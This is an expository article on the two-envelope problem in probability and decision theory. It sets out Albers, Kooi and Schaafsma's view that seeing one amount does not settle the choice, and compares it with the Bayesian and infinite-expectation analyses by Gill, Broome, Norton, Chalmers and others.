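# Albers, Kooi and Schaafsma on the Two-Envelope Problem

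## The two envelopes and the fallacy in the argument for swapping

The two-envelope problem is a puzzle in probability theory and in decision theory, the study of how to choose under uncertainty. An organiser puts money into two identical envelopes, twice as much in one as in the other, and shuffles them. A player picks one at random and may keep the money in it. Before the player opens it, the organiser offers to swap it for the other. Nothing distinguishes the two envelopes, so swapping looks pointless. Yet a short calculation seems to show that the other envelope holds, on average, a quarter more than the one the player picked, whichever that is.

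Most writers on the puzzle try to explain what is wrong with that calculation. Albers, Kooi and Schaafsma (2005), in *Trying to Resolve the Two-Envelope Problem*, do the same, then ask what a player should do after opening the envelope and seeing the amount. They conclude that this second question has no satisfactory answer.

The puzzle grew out of older ones about neckties and wallets. In 1943 the mathematician Maurice Kraitchik described two people who each claim to have the finer necktie. A third person judges, and the winner must give his tie to the loser. Each man reasons that he may lose his own tie but may also win a better one, so the bet seems to favour both. Martin Gardner retold the story with wallets in 1982 and admitted that he could find no simple way to explain the players' mistake. The envelope version appeared at the end of that decade. In *The Other Person's Envelope is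 Always Greener* (1989), the economist Barry Nalebuff credits the first solution to the statistician Sandy Zabell, who had written about the puzzle as the "exchange paradox".

### The switching argument

Gill (2020), in *Anna Karenina and The Two Envelopes Problem*, sets out the reasoning in twelve short steps. Write A for the amount in the chosen envelope and B for the amount in the other. The core of the argument is then:

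1. A is the smaller amount with probability 1/2 and the larger amount with probability 1/2.
2. If A is the smaller amount, the other envelope holds 2A. If A is the larger amount, the other envelope holds A/2.
3. So B is 2A with probability 1/2 and A/2 with probability 1/2.
4. The expected value of B is therefore (1/2)·2A + (1/2)·(A/2) = 5A/4.
5. Since 5A/4 is more than A, the player should swap.

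The argument for swapping applies whichever envelope the player holds. After swapping, the player can therefore repeat it, conclude that they should swap back, and continue this way forever.

The conclusion must be wrong. Let X be the smaller amount, so that the larger is 2X, and suppose that X = x. The player is equally likely to hold x and gain x by swapping or to hold 2x and lose x, so the gain and loss balance, and each envelope is worth 3x/2 on average. The philosopher David Chalmers shows the contradiction another way in *The Two-Envelope Paradox*. If B is worth 1.25 times A on average, then the same reasoning with the letters exchanged makes A worth 1.25 times B, and positive, finite averages cannot satisfy both.

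This shows that swapping a sealed envelope makes no difference, but not what is wrong with the argument for swapping. Gill insists on this point because one of the steps above must be wrong, and a proof that there is no reason to swap does not identify which. Nalebuff had the same complaint about many of the readers who sent him solutions. They observed that the total in the two envelopes is fixed and that the player is equally likely to hold one third or two thirds of it. Nalebuff accepted this as a reason not to trade before opening the envelopes, but not as an explanation of the error, because the problem returns when a player sees an amount, say $10, and reasons from there.

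### Averages before and after looking

An expected value is a weighted average: multiply each possible amount by its probability and add up the results. Ackermans (2025), in *Four Formal Versions of The Two-Envelope Paradox*, gives the example of a player who knows that the envelopes hold $50 and $100. The expected value of A is (1/2)·50 + (1/2)·100 = $75, an amount that is in neither envelope. (Ackermans assumes, for simplicity, that twice the money is worth exactly twice as much to the player. The calculations below assume the same.)

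A conditional expectation is the average of one quantity given the value of another. If Ackermans's player opens the chosen envelope and finds $50, the average of B given A = 50 is $100, because only one possibility is left. Given A = 100, it is $50. This player has nothing to gain from swapping before looking, but after looking knows to swap $50 and keep $100.

Step 4 of the switching argument ends in 5A/4, which still contains A. According to Gill, probabilists and statisticians tend to read this as a conditional expectation. On that reading, the claim is that B averages 5a/4 given A = a, for any value a that the chosen envelope might hold. A player who could show that swapping is favourable for every a might as well swap without opening the envelope.

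To check the claim for a given a, the player needs a prior, which is a probability distribution for the smaller amount X that the player holds before opening an envelope. A prior can describe a real procedure, such as an organiser drawing the smaller amount by lot from a known list, or the player's own degrees of belief about an amount already in the envelope. Gill stresses that the mathematics is the same in both cases.

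### Where the argument fails

The error is in step 3. Because the player picks at random, the chance of having picked the smaller amount is 1/2 whatever the two amounts are. But step 3, read as a statement about a particular a, requires that the chance still be 1/2 given that the chosen envelope holds a, for every a. In Gill's terms, the pick is independent of X, but the argument treats it as independent of A. Zabell's solution, as Nalebuff reports it, rests on the same objection, that one may not assume gain and loss are equally likely no matter what amount the player sees.

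Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, gives the correct chance. Suppose that the amounts are whole numbers, and write p(x) for the prior probability that the smaller amount is x. A player can come to hold a in two ways:

- The smaller amount is a, and the player picked the smaller. This has probability p(a)·(1/2).
- The smaller amount is a/2, and the player picked the larger. This has probability p(a/2)·(1/2).

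The halves cancel, and the chance that a is the smaller amount is

p(a) / (p(a) + p(a/2)).

This probability equals 1/2 only when p(a) and p(a/2) are equal. Suppose the smaller amount is equally likely to be any whole number of dollars from 1 to 100. A player who finds $40 faces even odds, since p(40) = p(20). A player who finds $41 must have the smaller amount, because half of 41 is not a whole number and so p(41/2) is zero. A player who finds $140 must have the larger amount, because the smaller one cannot exceed $100.

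Swapping can be worthwhile even when a is more likely to be the larger amount. If q is the chance that a is the smaller amount, B averages 2a·q + (a/2)·(1 − q), which is more than a whenever q is more than 1/3. Plus Magazine gives the equivalent condition that the chance of holding the larger amount is below 2/3. It adds that the odds might change because a player who finds a very large sum may well doubt that anyone put twice as much into the other envelope. If p(a/2) is three times p(a), for instance, then q is 1/4, B averages 7a/8, and the player does better to keep the envelope.

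Gill proves that no prior can make the odds even for every a, as long as the prior is a genuine probability distribution. The proof is short when X has a finite average. A has the same average as X when the player holds the smaller envelope, and twice that average when the player holds the larger. So the amount in the chosen envelope cannot be independent of whether it is the smaller one, and on the whole a large amount is evidence of holding the larger envelope. But the chance of holding the smaller amount need not fall steadily as a rises, as the jump from $40 to $41 illustrates.

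The figure of 5A/4 is correct in Nalebuff's main version of the game. You put some money in an envelope for Ali, then toss a hidden coin to decide whether to put double or half that amount in an envelope for Baba. If Ali finds $10, Baba's envelope is equally likely to hold $5 or $20, an average of $12.50. The odds are even whatever amount Ali finds, because the coin is tossed afterwards and independently of that amount. Nalebuff lets the two trade only if both agree, which complicates Ali's choice, but Ali should accept a free swap. In the standard puzzle, the organiser fills both envelopes before the player picks one, so no coin toss guarantees the even odds that the switching argument assumes for the amount the player holds.

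### Ten equally likely amounts

An argument that is right for nearly every amount can still be wrong overall. For example, let the smaller amount be 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32, 64, 128, 256 or 512, each with probability 1/10. The chosen envelope holds 1 with probability 1/20, since 1 occurs only in the pair (1, 2) and the player picks the smaller envelope half the time. Similarly, 1024 occurs only in the pair (512, 1024), so it also has probability 1/20. Every amount in between belongs to two pairs and has probability 1/10.

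| Amount a in the chosen envelope | Probability | Average of B given a | Average gain from swapping | Gain × probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/20 | 2 | +1 | +0.05 |
| 2 | 1/10 | 2.5 | +0.5 | +0.05 |
| 4 | 1/10 | 5 | +1 | +0.1 |
| 8 | 1/10 | 10 | +2 | +0.2 |
| 16 | 1/10 | 20 | +4 | +0.4 |
| 32 | 1/10 | 40 | +8 | +0.8 |
| 64 | 1/10 | 80 | +16 | +1.6 |
| 128 | 1/10 | 160 | +32 | +3.2 |
| 256 | 1/10 | 320 | +64 | +6.4 |
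| 512 | 1/10 | 640 | +128 | +12.8 |
| 1024 | 1/20 | 512 | −512 | −25.6 |

The switching argument is right for amounts from 2 to 512, because B is equally likely to be 2a or a/2 and so averages 5a/4. At 1, swapping always doubles the money. Together these ten amounts contribute an expected gain of 25.6 per game. Swapping loses money on average only at 1024, where the player always loses 512. That amount turns up once in twenty games on average, so it contributes an expected loss of 25.6, and a player who always swaps averages the same as one who never does.

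Making the list longer only moves the bad case to a higher amount. Adding 1024 to the possible smaller amounts makes swapping favourable at 1024 but a sure loss at 2048, and the gains and losses cancel again. The bad case disappears only if the list is endless. Equal weights on an endless list have an infinite total, so they form an improper prior, which is not a probability distribution.

### The paradox and the problem

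Albers and colleagues distinguish the paradox from the problem, which much of the literature conflates. The paradox is the fallacious argument for switching, and pointing out the fallacy resolves it. The problem is how to use the amount found in the first envelope.

With the ten-amount prior, the player should look in the envelope, keep 1024 and swap any other amount. This strategy yields 179.05 on average, which is 25.6 more than the 153.45 from always swapping or never swapping. But the player in the original story is not given such a prior. On finding $40, this player would need to know how p(40) compares with p(20), and the rules of the game don't specify this.

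Albers, Kooi and Schaafsma draw on economics, psychology, logic, Bayesian statistics, the decision-theoretic side of mathematical statistics, and game theory. Their references include the Roman writer Aulus Gellius, Abraham Wald's *Statistical Decision Functions*, and a book of puzzles by the logician Raymond Smullyan. They also draw a lesson for statistics in general.

That last ambition reflects the article's origin. An earlier version was the second chapter of Casper Albers's doctoral thesis, *Distributional inference*, completed at the University of Groningen in 2003. Willem Schaafsma supervised the thesis (Albers 2019, *Toegepaste statistiek*); the other author, Barteld Kooi, is a logician. Most of the thesis is about the practical task of estimating an unknown distribution from a sample, with measurements of pollution in Dutch waters as a test case. The envelopes are among the "finger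 exercises" at the start, which illustrate a principle that also underlies the article's negative conclusion: information about something unknown is valuable only to someone who knows well enough how that information came about.

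## The authors' view: seeing one amount does not settle the choice

The reasoning behind Albers, Kooi and Schaafsma's negative conclusion is easiest to follow in a game with a die, an exercise that comes before the envelope problem in Albers's thesis.

### The die and the informant

Suppose someone rolls a fair die and tells you that the number is even. According to *Distributional inference*, the chance of a six then depends on how your informant decides what to tell you. You cannot automatically conclude that it is 1/3 because six is one of the three even numbers.

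Albers and Schaafsma (2001) work the example out in *How to assign probabilities if you must*. The informant sees the die and must make one true statement out of three: the number is even, it is a multiple of three, or it is neither. Only a six gives the informant a choice, and you don't know which statement they would choose. Suppose you hear "even". If the informant would call a six "even", then two, four and six are equally likely, so the chance of a six is 1/3. If the informant would call a six "a multiple of three", the number can't be a six.

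Further evidence about the informant can overturn either answer. Suppose you see the informant flip a coin before saying "even". The number must then be a six, because the informant would not need a coin otherwise. If you took the flip to show only that the informant picks between the two statements with equal probability, you would wrongly put the chance of a six at 1/5.

Without such evidence, Albers and Schaafsma look for a compromise. The less probability an assignment gives to the true number, the more heavily they penalise it. The naive assignment, which always treats the numbers that fit the statement as equally likely, does badly because another assignment has a lower average penalty whichever habit the informant has. Two of the criteria they consider give a chance of about 0.20 for a six after "even", and a more cautious one gives 0.25. They find none of these figures compelling,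 but they think the figures are close enough together to be reasonable.

Similarly, the player in the envelope problem doesn't know how the organiser chose the amounts. In the die game, the informant's habit can only move the chance of a six between 0 and 1/3, but for a player who finds $40, the chance of holding the smaller amount can be anything from 0 to 1. *Two envelopes problem*, an older Wikipedia article, summarises the view of Albers, Kooi and Schaafsma that without some probability ingredient, nobody can argue that one action is better than another.

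### Choosing a rule in advance

In the 1940s Abraham Wald founded a branch of statistics for people who don't know the state of the world and have no probabilities for it. Leonard Savage developed it, and the 2005 article cites both. Albers and Schaafsma describe the first step as a shift of attention from the observation someone made to every observation they might have made. The statistician chooses a rule that covers all of them, then works out how well the rule does on average in each possible state of the world.

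Applying this to the envelopes is standard decision theory, not something peculiar to Albers, Kooi and Schaafsma. The unknown state of the world is the smaller amount, x. A switching rule gives, for each amount a that the player might see, the probability s(a) of swapping. For a fixed x:

- Half the time the player holds x, swaps with probability s(x), and gains x by doing so.
- Half the time the player holds 2x, swaps with probability s(2x), and loses x by doing so.

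The average gain compared with always keeping is therefore

(x/2)(s(x) − s(2x)).

Always swapping makes both probabilities 1, so the gain is zero.

Under the rule "swap below 10", a player whose envelopes hold $8 and $16 swaps the $8 and keeps the $16, so always ends up with $16 instead of the $12 average from keeping. The gain is x/2, here $4, whenever x is at least 5 but less than 10. The gain is zero for smaller pairs, where the player always swaps, and for larger pairs, where the player never does. The rule therefore never does worse on average than keeping and sometimes does better. In decision theory, this means it dominates keeping, and it also dominates always swapping. A player who instead swaps only amounts of $10 or more loses x/2 when x is between 5 and 10.

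This makes the amount in the envelope useful even without a prior. But "swap below 100" also dominates keeping, though it gains only when x is at least 50 and less than 100. With $8 and $16 in the envelopes, the lower threshold is better by $4, and with $80 and $160, the higher one is better by $40. Ranking the two rules therefore requires a view about x. The player had such a view in the earlier example with ten equally likely smaller amounts, where "swap below 1024" was the best rule.

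The difficulty also affects the single decision. Suppose the player finds $8. "Swap below 10" and "Swap below 6" both dominate keeping, but a player who follows the first swaps the $8, and a player who follows the second keeps it. Any other amount also has thresholds on both sides of it. Domination therefore gives the player a reason not to ignore the amount, but no reason to swap or keep the particular amount found.

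### Judging rules by their worst case

Wald took the minimax criterion for choosing among such rules from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theory of games. Under this criterion, the best rule is the one whose worst case is least bad. If the envelopes may hold any positive amount, no rule can guarantee a fixed sum, because no gain exceeds x/2 and x may be a fraction of a cent.

No rule can guarantee even a fixed share of x. If a rule guaranteed 1 per cent, s would have to fall by at least 0.02 every time the amount doubled, and so by more than 1 over 51 doublings. This is impossible because s is a probability. A smaller share leads to the same contradiction after more doublings, since the falls s(x) − s(2x), s(2x) − s(4x) and so on can never add up to more than 1.

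So the best worst case is no gain, and always keeping achieves it as well as "swap below 10" does. The two rules are therefore equally good under minimax, even though only "swap below 10" uses the amount. Albers and Schaafsma criticize minimax more generally, saying that it is often too conservative and can lead a statistician to disregard the observations completely.

They prefer a variant that compares each rule with the best that someone who knew the state of the world could have done. The shortfall is called the regret, and the aim is to make the largest regret as small as possible. This doesn't help with the envelopes either. A player who knew x could gain x/2. Over any three successive doublings, s must fall by less than 1/2 at least once, and at that doubling the regret is more than x/4. So if the amounts have no limit, every rule has unlimited regret.

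Knowing something about the amounts changes this. Suppose the smaller amount x is one of the ten values $1, $2, $4, and so on up to $512. The player can always swap on seeing $1 and lower the probability of swapping by 0.1 at each doubling, reaching zero at $1024. The gain is then x/20 for every pair, even if the player doesn't know how likely each pair is. With a hundred such values instead of ten, the same method guarantees only x/200.

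A player who knows a lower limit on the amounts can guarantee a fixed average gain. If the smaller amount is at least $1 and the player uses the rule s(a) = 1/a, then s(x) − s(2x) = 1/(2x), and the average gain is (x/2)·1/(2x) = 1/4 for every x. No rule can guarantee more. To guarantee a gain of g, s would have to fall by at least 2g between 1 and 2, g between 2 and 4, g/2 between 4 and 8, and so on. These minimum falls add up to 4g, which cannot exceed 1.

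But this is a poor solution. When the envelopes hold $500 and $1000, the player gains only 25 cents on average, while "swap below 1000" would gain $250. The rule also has the player swap only two times in three on finding $1.50, which must be the smaller amount because the larger is at least $2. A rule that always swaps there dominates this one, since it keeps the guarantee and does better for some pairs. The guarantee also depends on the minimum amount. A minimum of $100 would raise it to $25, and the original story gives no minimum.

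### Does random swapping solve the problem?

A well-known trick seems to get around this. Gill traces it to a puzzle that Thomas Cover published in 1987. One player writes two different numbers on slips of paper. The other picks a slip at random, looks at it, and must say whether its number is the larger. The second player can be right more than half the time by drawing a random number, from a distribution that gives every interval some probability, and treating it as the number on the unseen slip. The answer is certain to be right if the random number falls between the two written numbers, and is right half the time otherwise. *Using the Cover Guessing Game Strategy to Predict the Results of Stochastic Processes* (2026) says David Blackwell probably discovered the trick earlier, and stresses that the reasoning depends on an even chance of picking either slip.

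*A Generalized Cover's Problem* (2018) replaces the number the player draws with any strictly increasing function f, where f(a) is the probability of declaring a the larger number. If the numbers are u and v, with v the larger, the player is right with probability 1/2 + (f(v) − f(u))/2. This has the same form as the gain formula for the envelopes, because declaring a number the larger corresponds to keeping the envelope.

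McDonnell and Abbott (2009), in *Randomized switching in the two-envelope problem*, applied the method to the envelopes. Their player swaps at random, with a probability that falls smoothly as the amount rises, and does better on average than by never swapping. McDonnell, Grant and colleagues (2011), in *Gain from the two-envelope problem via information asymmetry*, add that the method can always bring a gain when the player doesn't know how the amounts arose. They are right, because if the swap probability s is strictly decreasing, then s(x) is greater than s(2x) for every x. The player therefore gains on average on every pair, whereas "swap below 10" gains only on some.

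The size of the gain is another matter. The table gives the average gain in dollars for two thresholds and two smooth rules.

| Rule | $8 and $16 | $80 and $160 | $800 and $1600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always keep, or always swap | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Swap below 10 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Swap below 100 | 0 | 40 | 0 |
| Swap with probability 10/(10 + a) | 0.68 | 2.09 | 2.45 |
| Swap with probability 100/(100 + a) | 0.26 | 6.84 | 20.92 |

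As with the two thresholds, one of the two smooth rules is better for small pairs and the other for large ones. A rule that gains on average for every pair may still gain too little to matter. For example, a player could draw a random threshold from an exponential distribution with an average of $10 and swap any amount below it. If the envelopes hold $800 and $1600, the average gain is positive but smaller than 10⁻³² dollars.

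Repeatedly doubling and halving any amount produces a chain of amounts. Under any of these rules, the probability of swapping can fall by at most 1 in total along the chain, and the gain on each pair of neighbouring amounts is proportional to the fall between them. "Swap below 10" puts the entire fall between two neighbouring amounts, while a smooth rule spreads it over many. If the probability falls by the full 1 on every chain, the player can gain more on one pair only by gaining less on another. So no rule dominates "swap below 10" or either of the smooth rules in the table. Choosing among them means deciding which pairs the organiser is likely to have used, which the player doesn't know.

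McDonnell and colleagues show that if the player knows the distribution of the amounts, the best rule for swapping is deterministic and does better than a randomized one.

Treating the other side as an opponent doesn't produce a solution either. *Guess the Larger Number* (2016) analyses Cover's puzzle as a game in which one side wins what the other loses. It finds that blind guessing is a minimax strategy, but that the person who writes the numbers has no minimax strategy. In the envelope game, an organiser can draw the smaller amount at random, with equal chances, from a list of N amounts, each double the one before. The player's gain, as a share of the smaller amount, then averages at most 1/(2N) under any rule. A longer list always lowers that limit, so no list is best for the organiser.

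### When to return a problem to its owner

Albers's thesis offers a test for when a problem is beyond a statistician. If the data are limited, different reasonable methods may give different answers, and the statistician should decline to answer when the differences are too large. Albers and Schaafsma accept a spread from 0.20 to 0.25 in the die problem, but the differences in the envelope problem seem far too large. A player who finds $40 keeps it under "swap below 10" and swaps it under "swap below 100", and no other rule dominates either of these rules.

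In *Reflections on Fourteen Cryptic Issues Concerning the Nature of Statistical Inference*, Kardaun, Salomé and colleagues (2003), mostly statisticians at Groningen and including Schaafsma, turn this into general advice. They think that when well-trained people with the same data arrive at very different probabilities, it is better to say that "nobody knows". They write that some problems should go back to their owner without a specific answer, and they cite Albers's thesis there.

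In the published discussion, the statistician José Bernardo objects that even someone who distrusts priors should aim for rules that can be derived from a prior or a sequence of priors. Under suitable conditions, these are the rules that no other rule dominates. The Groningen group replies that this is at most a minimum requirement, and that so many rules usually meet it that the real problem is choosing among them. This is true of the two-envelope problem, but the reply doesn't show that a player who has a prior should hesitate to use it.

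A comment by another discussant, Tore Schweder, is harder to answer. He says that scientists can hold back when their data are bad, but people have to make decisions whether the data are good or bad. The Groningen group answers that "not making a decision" can be one of the options. That may be true for a statistician asked for advice, but a player who declines to decide keeps the envelope. The negative conclusion is therefore less of a problem for the adviser than for the player. The player can still act on a hunch, but has no argument that someone with a different hunch would have to accept.

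Albers and Schaafsma conclude that, in statistics generally, a model must include the source of the information as well as its content. They think statisticians often overlook this, and give an exercise from a 1960 probability textbook as an example. A bridge player announces that his hand of thirteen cards contains an ace or, in a second version, the ace of hearts. The reader has to find the chance that he holds another ace. Albers and Schaafsma call the problem ill-posed because the textbook doesn't state what else the player could have announced or what rules he had to follow.

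## The Bayesian view: start from a prior

A Bayesian treats probabilities as degrees of belief and revises them by Bayes' rule. On this view, the player can solve the problem without knowing how the organiser chose the amounts. The player must have some idea of which amounts are likely, and a prior expressing that idea determines what to do with any amount in the envelope. Zabell, whom Gill describes as a subjective Bayesian, has a third person fill the envelopes, so the players' beliefs about that person affect their choices. Nalebuff also uses Bayes' rule. Neath and Farrar, in *Paradox Problems as a Tool for Understanding Statistical Reasoning*, summarise a Bayesian solution that the statisticians Ronald Christensen and Jessica Utts published in 1992.

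Neath and Farrar explain the fallacy as confusing evidence with belief. Suppose the player finds $40. The chance of finding $40 was 1/2 whether the envelopes hold $20 and $40 or $40 and $80, so the $40 supports both pairs equally. The error in the switching argument is to treat this equal support as equal probability.

For whole-number amounts, combining this evidence with the prior gives a simple rule. The player should swap when

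p(a) > p(a/2)/2.

The player keeps a only if a/2 was at least twice as likely as a to be the smaller amount. The player always swaps an odd amount.

Suppose one player believes that p(x) falls by 1 per cent with each extra dollar, so that the smaller amount averages $100. Then p(40) is 0.82 times p(20), and the other envelope is worth $47 on average. The player therefore swaps $40, and would swap any even amount up to $136. Another player believes that p(x) falls by 5 per cent with each extra dollar, so that the smaller amount averages $20. For this player, p(40) is 0.36 times p(20) and the other envelope is worth about $36 on average, so the player keeps the $40.

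Both players reason correctly, but nothing in the story supports 1 per cent over 5 per cent. In *Distributional inference*, Albers emphasises this difficulty of putting numbers on conditional probabilities, which arises with both the envelopes and the die. Albers and Schaafsma (2001) say that the necessary compromise "goes beyond mathematical theory" and that the result may be almost compelling, merely reasonable, or not really agreeable, depending on the context.

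A Bayesian can fairly reply that the decision requires much less than a full prior. A player who finds $40 only needs to judge whether $40 was more than half as likely as $20 to be the smaller amount. Two people with very different priors may agree on that. But a player who has no idea what sort of sum the organiser had in mind can't answer even this question with any confidence.

### Which prior makes the amount uninformative?

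Such a player might look for a prior that expresses complete ignorance. If, under that prior, the amount found gave no information about which envelope held more, the odds would be even for every a, as the switching argument requires.

The obvious candidate is a flat prior, which favours no amount over any other. For amounts on an endless list of doublings, equal weights do make the odds even. They don't if the amounts can be any positive number. In that case the prior is a density g, which gives probability per dollar, and *The Two-Envelope Paradox* by Chalmers gives the chance that a is the smaller amount as

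2g(a) / (2g(a) + g(a/2)).

To see where the 2 comes from, suppose the player finds between $99 and $101. If this is the smaller amount, it lies in a range $2 wide. If it is the larger, the smaller amount lies between $49.50 and $50.50, a range $1 wide. Under a flat density, the first case is twice as probable as the second, so the chance of holding the smaller amount is 2/3 rather than 1/2. The other envelope is then worth 1.5a on average, so swapping looks even better than in the original argument.

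The same odds appear in the earlier example with whole-dollar amounts from 1 to 100. A player who finds $40 is equally likely to have the smaller or the larger amount, while one who finds $41 must have the smaller. So there are three equally likely ways to find $40 or $41, and in two of them the player has the smaller amount.

Chalmers points out that the philosophers Paul Castell and Diderik Batens used the formula without the 2 in a proof about densities, which made the proof invalid. Nalebuff concludes that even odds would require a constant density, and Gill complains that many well-known writers made this mistake. (Gill's own example of a flat density gives 1/2 where it should give 2/3.)

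The odds are even at every a only if g(a/2) is twice g(a). A density proportional to 1/x has this property. It gives equal weight to every range whose upper end is twice its lower end, such as $4 to $8 or $8 to $16. Gill derives the same density from ignorance. A player who knows nothing about an amount also knows nothing about any multiple of it, so the prior should stay the same when every amount is multiplied by a constant. Only a density proportional to 1/x does so for every constant. But there are infinitely many such doublings, both upwards and down towards zero, so the total weight is infinite and the prior is improper.

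Gill does not think that ground alone is enough to dismiss the switching argument, because proper probability distributions can come as close as one likes to the improper prior. Suppose the smaller amount lies between one cent and $10 million, with density proportional to 1/x. Whenever the player finds between two cents and $10 million, which happens about 29 times in 30, the other envelope is equally likely to hold twice as much or half as much.

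No proper prior makes the chance of holding the smaller envelope 1/2 for every amount. The short proof in the first section assumed that X has a finite average, but Gill extends it to every proper prior by replacing each amount with its arctangent. The arctangent rises with the amount but stays below a fixed limit, so the larger amount still has the larger arctangent, the averages are finite, and the same proof applies. Gill also shows that a large amount is evidence of holding the larger envelope, in the sense that, for any cutoff, the chance of holding the smaller envelope is at least 1/2 on average over the amounts below it and at most 1/2 on average over the rest.

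Gill's less familiar result concerns a sequence of proper priors under which the odds get ever nearer to even for almost all amounts the player might find. He proves that the distributions of X and 2X must then become indistinguishable, so the probability that X lies between any given amount and its double shrinks to zero. He also proves that X becomes almost certain to fall below any fixed fraction of its own average, however small.

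The prior from one cent to $10 million already shows this tendency. The smaller amount averages about $483,000, but half the time it is less than $316.

### Broome's prior

The case for always swapping requires only that B average more than a for every a, even if the odds aren't even. A proper prior can meet this condition. The philosopher John Broome showed this in a 1995 article, also called *The Two-Envelope Paradox*, in response to the suggestion that a Bayesian with a prior would escape the puzzle. Nalebuff had constructed a similar prior in 1989 but made arithmetic errors.

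In Broome's best-known example, the smaller amount is a power of 2, with

P(X = 2ⁿ) = 2ⁿ/3ⁿ⁺¹ for n = 0, 1, 2, and so on.

The amounts 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on therefore have probabilities 1/3, 2/9, 4/27, 8/81 and so on. Each probability is two thirds of the one before, and they add up to 1.

A player who finds 1 must have the smaller amount and doubles it by swapping. For any larger a, p(a) is two thirds of p(a/2), which is more than the half that the Bayesian rule requires. The chance that the other envelope holds more is (2/3)/(1 + 2/3) = 2/5. (Gill's text has 3/5, a misprint.) The other envelope is therefore worth

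(2/5)·2a + (3/5)·(a/2) = 1.1a

on average. The odds are slightly against the player, but swapping is favourable at every amount, so it seems that the player should swap without looking.

The Bayesian rule can favour swapping at every a only if X has an infinite average. Multiplying both sides of the rule by a gives a·p(a) > (a/2)·p(a/2). The average of X is the sum of the terms x·p(x), so if the rule holds at every a, these terms grow with each doubling and their sum is infinite. Under Broome's prior they are 1/3, 4/9, 16/27 and so on. Gill argues more generally that if B averages more than a whenever A = a, then B must average more than A overall, but the two averages are equal by symmetry. Both can hold only if the averages are infinite.

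Norton (1998) explains in *When the Sum of Our Expectations Fails Us* how the infinite average produces the illusion. He studies a family of priors in which each pair is k times as likely as the one before, with k between 1/2 and 1. Broome's prior is the case k = 2/3. To find the average gain from always swapping, the player has to add up infinitely many gains and losses, and the total depends on how the player groups them.

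Grouped by the smaller amount x, they cancel. For each pair, the player is as likely to gain x as to lose x, so every group contributes zero. Grouped by the amount a in the chosen envelope, every group is positive:

| Amount a | Probability | Average of B given a | Average gain × probability | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.167 | 2 | 0.167 | 0.167 |
| 2 | 0.278 | 2.2 | 0.056 | 0.222 |
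| 4 | 0.185 | 4.4 | 0.074 | 0.296 |
| 8 | 0.123 | 8.8 | 0.099 | 0.395 |
| 16 | 0.082 | 17.6 | 0.132 | 0.527 |
| … | … | … | … | … |
| 1,024 | 0.0072 | 1,126.4 | 0.740 | 2.96 |
| … | … | … | … | … |
| 1,048,576 | 0.000125 | 1,153,433.6 | 13.1 | 52.6 |

The running total up to a = 2ᴺ is (1/6)(4/3)ᴺ, which grows without limit. Each running total leaves out the loss of a player who swaps 2ᴺ⁺¹ for 2ᴺ, and this loss is as large as the total itself. In the example with ten equally likely amounts, the last row of the table contained the missing loss, but here there is no last row.

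Grouping by the amount in the other envelope makes the average gain from swapping negative in every group, which seems to show that the player should never swap. Norton concludes that the average gain from always swapping doesn't exist, just as 1 − 1 + 1 − 1 + … has no sum.

He nevertheless defends the advice to swap at each particular amount. Suppose the first player finds $16 and the second finds $32. Under Broome's prior, the first expects to gain $1.60 by swapping and the second expects to gain $3.20. Both are right, because each figure is an average over the games in which that player has that amount. If the first player instead announces the $16 before the second has looked, the second should refuse to trade, because the second player would lose $1.60 on average by trading.

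By the gain formula for switching rules, the rule "swap any amount up to 2ᴺ" gains only on the pair 2ᴺ and 2ᴺ⁺¹. Its average gain over Broome's prior is (1/6)(4/3)ᴺ, the same as the running total. Raising the limit always increases this gain, but a player with no limit always swaps, and so gains nothing on average from any pair. A Bayesian with this prior therefore knows what to do after seeing any given amount, but has no best rule to adopt in advance.

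### Replies to the infinite average

Broome thought that nobody had yet solved the paradox satisfactorily. Chalmers first regarded the infinite case as counterintuitive but harmless, because if both averages are infinite, B can average 1.1 times A while A averages 1.1 times B. He later decided that this resolved the numerical contradiction but not the question of whether to switch envelopes.

Chalmers (2002), in *The St. Petersburg Two-Envelope Paradox*, isolates the problem with a different game. The organiser fills each envelope separately by tossing a coin until it lands heads, and puts in $2ⁿ if that happens on the nth toss. Each possible n adds $1 to the average, so each envelope is worth an infinite amount on average, yet always contains a finite sum. Any amount the player finds is therefore less than the other envelope's average, so the player would rather have the other envelope,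 but this is no reason to prefer it before looking.

Chalmers concludes that one form of dominance reasoning is invalid. If option B is better than option A given each possible value of some unknown quantity, it doesn't follow that B is better overall. When the averages are infinite, swapping may be favourable at every a, but the step from there to swapping unseen is invalid. When they are finite, the switching argument fails at an earlier step, because swapping isn't favourable at every a. Chalmers leaves open exactly when dominance reasoning is safe. Ackermans surveys five versions of the infinite argument and reaches a similar verdict, finding a formal error in one and a questionable decision rule in the other four.

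The philosophers Michael Clark and Nicholas Shackel think that infinity alone doesn't explain the error. Shackel (2007), in *Paradoxes of Probability*, describes what they call "best paradoxical" cases, in which the gains grouped by a add up to a finite number. For example, let

P(X = 2ⁿ) = (3/4)/2ⁿ − (3/8)/4ⁿ for n = 0, 1, 2, and so on.

These probabilities add up to 1, and swapping is again favourable at every a. The average of X is still infinite, but the gains grouped by a now add up to 37.5 cents, so one can't reject the calculation for giving an infinite answer.

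They propose that an average must be split up in a way that respects how the game works causally. The procedure treats the two envelopes alike, so the player may average over possible totals A + B, which gives an average gain of zero, but not over values of A alone. This gives the right answer for sealed envelopes, although Shackel acknowledges that the proposal is controversial. He extends it to opened envelopes, and thinks the argument for swapping there also leads the player to the wrong calculation. But a point Norton made in 1998 seems decisive against this extension. In repeated games under Broome's prior, players who find $16 and swap gain $1.60 on average.

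Economists can also try to avoid the paradox by counting utility, the value of money to the player, instead of dollars. Daniel Bernoulli proposed in the eighteenth century that each doubling of a sum adds the same amount of utility. Under Broome's prior, a player who finds $16 then has a 2/5 chance of gaining one unit and a 3/5 chance of losing one, so the player keeps the money. But an organiser could restore the paradox by choosing prizes whose utilities, rather than dollar values, follow Broome's prior, unless utility has an upper bound. Nalebuff proves that players who would swap at every amount must have unbounded expected utility, so a player with bounded utility must be willing to keep at least one amount.

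Gill thinks this too is too easy an answer, since scientists and financial analysts often find distributions with infinite averages useful. He argues that the problem arises even when everything is finite. Suppose the organiser uses Broome's prior but never makes the smaller amount more than 2⁴⁶ dollars, about $70 trillion. Swapping is then favourable at every amount except 2⁴⁷ dollars, which turns up about once in 750 million games. The smaller amount averages about $745,000, but more than half the time it is only $1 or $2. About 87 per cent of the average comes from games where the smaller amount is at least 2⁴⁰ dollars, which happen about once in 12 million games, so a player would probably not see one in a million games.

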